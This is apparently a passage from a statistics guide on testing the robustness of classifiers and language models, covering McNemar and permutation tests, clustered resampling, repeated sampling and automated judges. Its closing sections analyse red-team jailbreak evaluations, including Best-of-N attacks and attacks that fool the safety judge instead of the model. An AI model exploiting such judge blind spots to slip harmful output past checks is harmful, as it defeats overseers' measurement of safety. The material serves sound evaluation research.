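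A two-sided permutation test on the networks needs at least four networks per method to give a significant result at the 0.05 level. There are 20 ways to divide six networks into two groups of three, so with three per method the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With four per method, it is 2/70, or about 0.03.

Both methods should get the same amount of tuning. Otherwise the comparison also measures how hard the experimenter worked on each one.

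### An example with handwritten digits

In a July 2026 study, two researchers examined whether adversarial training still helps when a network already has another defence. They used the MNIST digits and networks with one to six convolutional layers, the layers that detect patterns in an image. Each network had either no other defence, defensive distillation (training on the softened probabilities from an earlier network), or noise added to the gradients during training. The researchers call the added noise gradient masking, a narrower use of the term than in the discussion of weak attacks. For each of the 18 combinations of depth and defence, they trained one network with adversarial training and one without.

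The attack was FGSM with a budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. For adversarial training, the researchers added an attacked copy of each of the 60,000 training images to the training set. They then tested the networks on attacked versions of all 10,000 test images and applied McNemar's test to the six-layer networks. The last two columns below follow from the published gains and chi-squared values.

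| Other defence | Gain from adversarial training (points) | Chi-squared | Images only one network got right | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 894 | About 1,210 | 9.7 to 11.1 |
| Distillation | 4.6 | 356 | About 590 | 4.1 to 5.1 |
| Gradient noise | 2.2 | 145 | About 340 | 1.9 to 2.6 |

The square roots of the chi-squared values are *z* values of 30, 19 and 12, so sampling error can't explain any of the three gains, even after correcting for three tests. In each pair, the adversarially trained network is better at labelling digits like these under this attack. These tests compare accuracy under attack, not the drop in accuracy from clean to attacked digits. In the first row, though, most of the gain must come from a smaller drop, because networks without a defence already averaged about 98% on clean digits.

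The study doesn't describe any repeated training, so the chi-squared values don't show that adversarial training would help a new network. Better evidence is that adversarial training raised accuracy for all six network sizes in all three settings. If it made no difference, the probability of all 18 changes going in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁸, or less than 0.00001. The sizes and settings are not a random sample, but luck in training is unlikely to explain that pattern. The adversarially trained networks were also trained on more images, and adding randomly perturbed copies to the other networks' training set would have shown how much that mattered.

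The attack is a more serious limitation. FGSM takes a single step, and the researchers used the same code for training and testing. They acknowledge that another attack, or even another version of FGSM, could give different results. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues count using the same attack for both as a flaw, because a network can learn to resist the attack used in training but not others. The label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found is one way this can happen. The 10.4-point gain might shrink or disappear under an attack with many steps.

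The researchers also note that MNIST is an easy dataset, which raises the risk of overfitting, and that the two other defences need a lot of tuning to work well. Based on this dataset and this attack, they recommend adversarial training wherever suitable training data exist. They plan to test it against attacks not seen in training.

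## Repeated perturbations and classifiers whose answers vary

An experimenter with only 100 images can make ten noisy copies of each and compare every copy with its clean original. That gives 1,000 comparisons, but the experimenter should not count them as 1,000 separate images in McNemar's test. If the classifier misclassifies one noisy copy of a dark photograph, it will probably misclassify the other nine too, so they add much less information than nine new photographs would.

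### What ten copies are worth

Suppose each copy gets a score of +1, −1 or 0, as in the paired t-test. If every score has variance *v*, and the scores of two copies of the same image have a correlation of ρ, the total for an image with *m* copies has a variance of *mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v*. Independent scores would give only *mv*. The ratio between the two is the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

This is the factor given earlier for frames from one video. The ten copies give as much information as ten images if ρ is 0, and only as much as one image if ρ is 1.

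Suppose the noise breaks 35 of the 1,000 copies and repairs 10, the same counts as in the running example, but all 45 changes come from seven images. Five of the images have seven broken copies each, and the other two have five repaired copies each. The correlation is then about 0.61, and the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.61, or about 6.5. The 1,000 comparisons give about as much information as 1,000 / 6.5 = 154 independent ones. Making 100 copies of each image would raise this only to about 163, and no number of copies could raise it above 100 / 0.61, or about 164.

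If more images are available, 1,000 different images with one copy each are therefore a much better use of the same 1,000 perturbed predictions.

### Analysing copies of the same image

The simplest remedy is to average each image's scores over its ten copies and run a paired t-test on the 100 averages. In the example, five images average 0.7, two average −0.5 and the other 93 average 0.

A clustered version of McNemar's test uses each image's total instead. It divides the sum of the totals by the square root of the sum of their squares:

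*z* = (5 × 7 − 2 × 5) / √(5 × 7² + 2 × 5²) = 25 / √295 = 1.46

With one copy per image, every total is 1, −1 or 0, and the formula becomes the ordinary McNemar test. Because only seven images changed, the normal approximation is worth checking by reversing the signs of the seven totals in all 128 possible ways.

| Analysis | Statistic | p |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test on 1,000 copies (wrong) | 3.73 | 0.0002 |
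| Paired t-test on 100 image averages | 1.46 | 0.15 |
| Clustered McNemar test | 1.46 | 0.15 |
| All 128 sign reversals | None | 0.14 |

To get a confidence interval, the experimenter can resample whole images. The computer draws 100 images with replacement, keeps all ten copies of each, calculates the error increase, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this for repeated answers to the same question. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, likewise resampled whole questions, each with six paraphrases.

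A formula for the clustered standard error gives a similar interval without resampling. Miller's version for paired differences (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024) gives a standard error of 1.7 points here, compared with 0.67 if the copies were independent. The 95% interval for the error increase is then −0.8 to 5.8 points instead of 1.2 to 3.8. Another option is a mixed-effects model, which gives each group of related inputs its own random offset. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that this model accounts for the same correlation as Miller's formula if all pairs within a group are equally correlated.

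Miller also measured how much clustering matters on real test sets. One of them, MGSM, consists of 250 maths questions in ten languages, so it resembles an experiment with ten copies of each input. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a design effect of 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28. The 2,500 answers therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the ratio was 3.05. These ratios are for a single accuracy figure, and the correlation between losses of accuracy may be higher or lower.

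### How often a single input fails

Copies of one image are independent trials if the claim is only about that image. An experimenter can then ask whether the classifier mislabels the image under fewer than, say, 1% of random perturbations. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, test this with exact binomial probabilities:

1. Choose a threshold κ for the probability of an error, and a significance level.
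2. Take as the null hypothesis that the true probability is above κ.
3. Draw *n* random perturbations within the budget and count the errors, *k*.
4. Calculate the probability of *k* or fewer errors in *n* trials if the true probability were exactly κ. This is the p-value.
5. If it is below the significance level, conclude that the image meets the threshold. A second test in the opposite direction checks whether the image fails it.

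In Mu and Lim's example, the classifier makes two errors on 30 copies and the threshold is 1%. The p-value is 0.9967, so the image does not pass. They contrast this with an approximate method whose lower confidence limit is 1.53%, which they treat as a reason to reject the null hypothesis. But a lower limit above 1% is evidence that the image fails the threshold. An exact test for an error rate above 1% gives p = 0.036, so the two methods do not conflict.

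Even with no errors, thirty copies could not have shown that the image passes, because the p-value would be 0.99³⁰, or 0.74. As with the red-team prompts, supporting a threshold of 1% takes 299 trials without an error, and supporting a threshold of one in 10,000 takes nearly 30,000.

Mu and Lim (2024) applied the stricter threshold of one in 10,000 to CIFAR-10 classifiers in *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification*. The last column gives their lower bound on the share of inputs that meet this threshold.

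| Training | Clean accuracy | Survived a PGD attack | Met the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 1.25% | 84.20% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.90% |
| Designed for random perturbations | 93.82% | 0.71% | 90.63% |

The standard network looks slightly better than the adversarially trained one in the last column, although the attack succeeded against nearly everything it was tried on. The results of Sutton and colleagues suggest that passing the test is evidence only of robustness to random noise.

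The 2024 procedure also has an inflated false-alarm rate, because it keeps adding copies until one of its two tests is significant. An earlier method, *PRoA* (2022), uses a bound that remains valid when the stopping time depends on the data. However, its stated null hypothesis is that the classifier is robust enough, so in an ordinary significance test an input would pass by default.

Testing each image repeatedly takes a lot of computation and is often unnecessary, because one noisy copy of each image is enough to estimate average accuracy under random noise. Repeated tests are useful for finding out how many inputs the classifier handles reliably.

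### Language models that change their answers

A language model can classify inputs if the experimenter asks it for labels. It usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperatures above zero, the same question can get different answers on different runs. The mammography study described earlier avoided this by always taking the most probable output.

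Suppose a model is always right on 800 of 1,000 questions, always wrong on 100, and right half the time on the remaining 100. An experimenter asks every question once, then asks a reworded version that has no effect on the model. About 25 answers will go from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right, so the rewording will appear to change 50 outcomes.

The result is worse if the experimenter rewords only the 850 or so questions that the model got right the first time. The model will now get about 25 of those wrong, and there are no earlier errors in the set that it could correct to offset them. The flip rate is therefore 2.9%, even though the perturbation has no effect.

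McNemar's test on all 1,000 questions still has the right false-alarm rate, because random variation makes correct answers wrong as often as it makes wrong answers correct. But the random changes make a real effect harder to detect, and one clean and one perturbed answer per question aren't enough to tell which changes the perturbation caused.

The necessary control is a second clean run, as it was for hardware differences. If two clean runs differ on 50 questions, a difference of 52 between the clean and perturbed runs is no sign that the perturbation makes the answers less stable, but a difference of 120 is. Questions retested for a flip rate also need a second clean run, to show how many would have gone wrong anyway. Kaplan calls this a null test, and cites work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked the same questions again.

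Setting the temperature to zero may not remove the variation. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran reasoning methods 30 times each and found that scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more. Rounding differences, discussed earlier, are one possible cause. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the system under test. A model that answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may start always getting the first right and the second wrong.

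If the model answers with a single word and no prior reasoning, the experimenter can read the probability of each label, which removes the sampling noise. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, did this for several models that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing all the nouns pushed some models towards a single label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the questions in one test set, up from 52%. It kept 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but 49% after the researchers subtracted each label's average score. A large count of broken items can thus partly reflect a shift in the model's preferred label.

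### How many answers to collect

Repeated answers reduce the random variation, but they can't remove the variation between questions. If the experimenter collects *K* answers to each version of *n* questions and scores each question by the difference in its share of right answers, the variance of the average score is

(*D* + 2*A* / *K*) / *n*

Here *A* is the average variance of a single answer, and *D* is how much the perturbation's true effect varies from question to question. In the example, *A* is 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025. If *D* is 0.01, this is what repetition gains for the same precision:

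| Answers per version | Questions needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 58% | 117% |
| 5 | 33% | 167% |
| 10 | 25% | 250% |

Repeating questions is useful when few are available, but when new questions are easy to get, adding them improves precision more efficiently. The experimenter should average the repeated answers, because taking a majority vote would measure a different system, one that always answers several times and votes.

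Pairing and averaging over repeated answers can make a comparison much more sensitive on a small test set. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) considers two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming questions. With one answer per question, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 percentage points for significance. Pairing reduces this to 8, and pairing plus averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang finds that in paired comparisons, variation in a model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. Comparisons between clean and perturbed runs of one model should benefit in the same way.

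No single number of runs suits every test. Potatmitis and colleagues calculated that they needed at least nine to establish that the variation was large enough to matter, and used 30, which narrowed the typical 95% interval to less than two points. The best reasoning method in one of their comparisons beat its nearest rival in only 77% of paired runs, so a single run of each could easily have reversed the order. Thirty runs on the same 100 questions don't show how the model would do on 100 others, so the questions must remain the unit of analysis.

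### Testing whether the answers shift

The tests so far need a right answer for each question. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose one that needs none. It takes a single prompt and asks whether a perturbation changes the distribution of the model's answers:

1. Collect *k* answers to the original prompt and *k* to the perturbed one.
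2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the similarity between pairs of answers. One set of similarities compares the original answers with each other. The other compares original answers with perturbed ones. With 20 answers to each prompt, the sets contain 190 and 400 similarities.
3. Measure the gap between the two sets with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if their distributions are identical. This is the effect size.
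4. Pool all 2*k* answers, divide them at random into two groups of *k*, and recalculate the gap. Repeat this many times.
5. Calculate the p-value from these gaps, as in the earlier permutation test.

The similarities among the original answers serve as the clean-versus-clean control. The test shuffles the answers rather than the similarities, because all similarities that involve the same answer are correlated. Shuffling requires no further calls to the model.

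Rauba and colleagues tested nine models on a healthcare question, adding an instruction to play one of eight roles. They expected the four medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, not to change the answers, and the other four, such as comedian or child, to change them.

| Models | Significant shifts, medical roles | Significant shifts, other roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
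| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Six other small models | 7 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust, but Llama-3.1-8B follows the same pattern as the large models. The table contains 72 tests at the 0.05 level, all using one medical scenario. That many tests would produce three or four false alarms if no role had any effect. The researchers describe the paper as conceptual and call for stronger evidence.

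The null hypothesis is that the two answer distributions are identical, which is a much stronger claim than that the error rates are equal. For example, a model answering as a comedian may recommend the right treatment in the form of a joke, and the test can detect that change even though the error rate stays the same. The test can also miss a harmful change, because "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" may have very similar embeddings. A significant result shows that the answers changed, but someone still has to check whether they got worse.

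If the answer is just a label, embeddings aren't needed to compare answers. Suppose the model is right 18 times out of 20 on a clean question and 11 times out of 20 on the perturbed one. The two sets of answers are separate samples, so we can use Fisher's exact test, which gives p = 0.03 for that question. A claim about questions in general requires testing many questions, with one score for each.

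### When another model marks the answers

In many red-team evaluations, a second language model, the judge, decides which answers are harmful. The judge's mistakes then enter the error count. Suppose it recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. Here are three possible runs of 1,000 prompts:

| Run | Truly harmful | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Judge's count |
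|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20 | 18 | 196 | 214 |
| Attack that works | 100 | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Attack that only confuses the judge | 20 | 18 | 294 | 312 |

The working attack adds 80 harmful answers, but the judge's count rises by only 56. In the last row, the attack adds none, but the count rises by 98 because the attack distorts the text so that the judge wrongly flags 30% of harmless answers. McNemar's test would give a *z* of about 5 even if the judge's decisions on the two runs were independent, and more prompts would make this false result more significant.

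A common argument is that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge marks both runs. Kaplan makes this argument, except for changes that fall entirely within the judge's blind spots. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) distinguishes a constant bias, which cancels, from one that differs between groups, which doesn't. For yes-or-no verdicts, even constant error rates shrink the measured difference, as the second row shows.

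*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five kinds of attack on four models. People labeled 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.) Four other judges, tested on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, often had accuracy close to the 50% that guessing would give. Combining judges did not solve the problem, since on some topics the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

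The near-chance figure probably understates how well these judges do on ordinary answers. One judge had already misclassified every harmless answer in the set, so the set contained only difficult cases.

Attacks that try many times benefit most from a judge's mistakes. Best-of-N, for example, can collect up to 10,000 answers to a request and succeeds if the judge flags any of them as harmful. If the model gave 10,000 harmless answers, a judge that flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would still flag about ten. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that were truly harmful.

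That correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers the judge missed, and nobody labelled the unflagged answers. In a fuller check, people label random samples of flagged and unflagged answers from both the clean and perturbed runs. The experimenter can use these labels to estimate the judge's error rates in each run, then calculate the true rate of harmful answers. For the working attack, it is (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 10%.

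Judges also vary between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeating a comparison at a temperature of 1 changed the verdict 13.6% of the time on average. The paper recommends collecting 5 to 10 verdicts per comparison to find the borderline cases, then 20 to 50 for those.

Running the same judge repeatedly doesn't account for the choice of judge or the wording of its instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignore these choices were 53% to 70% too small in tests on safety and political ideology. Adding more data made the confidence intervals miss the true value more often, because they narrowed around an estimate that depended on one judge and one wording. Averaging verdicts across several judges and several wordings reduces this error.
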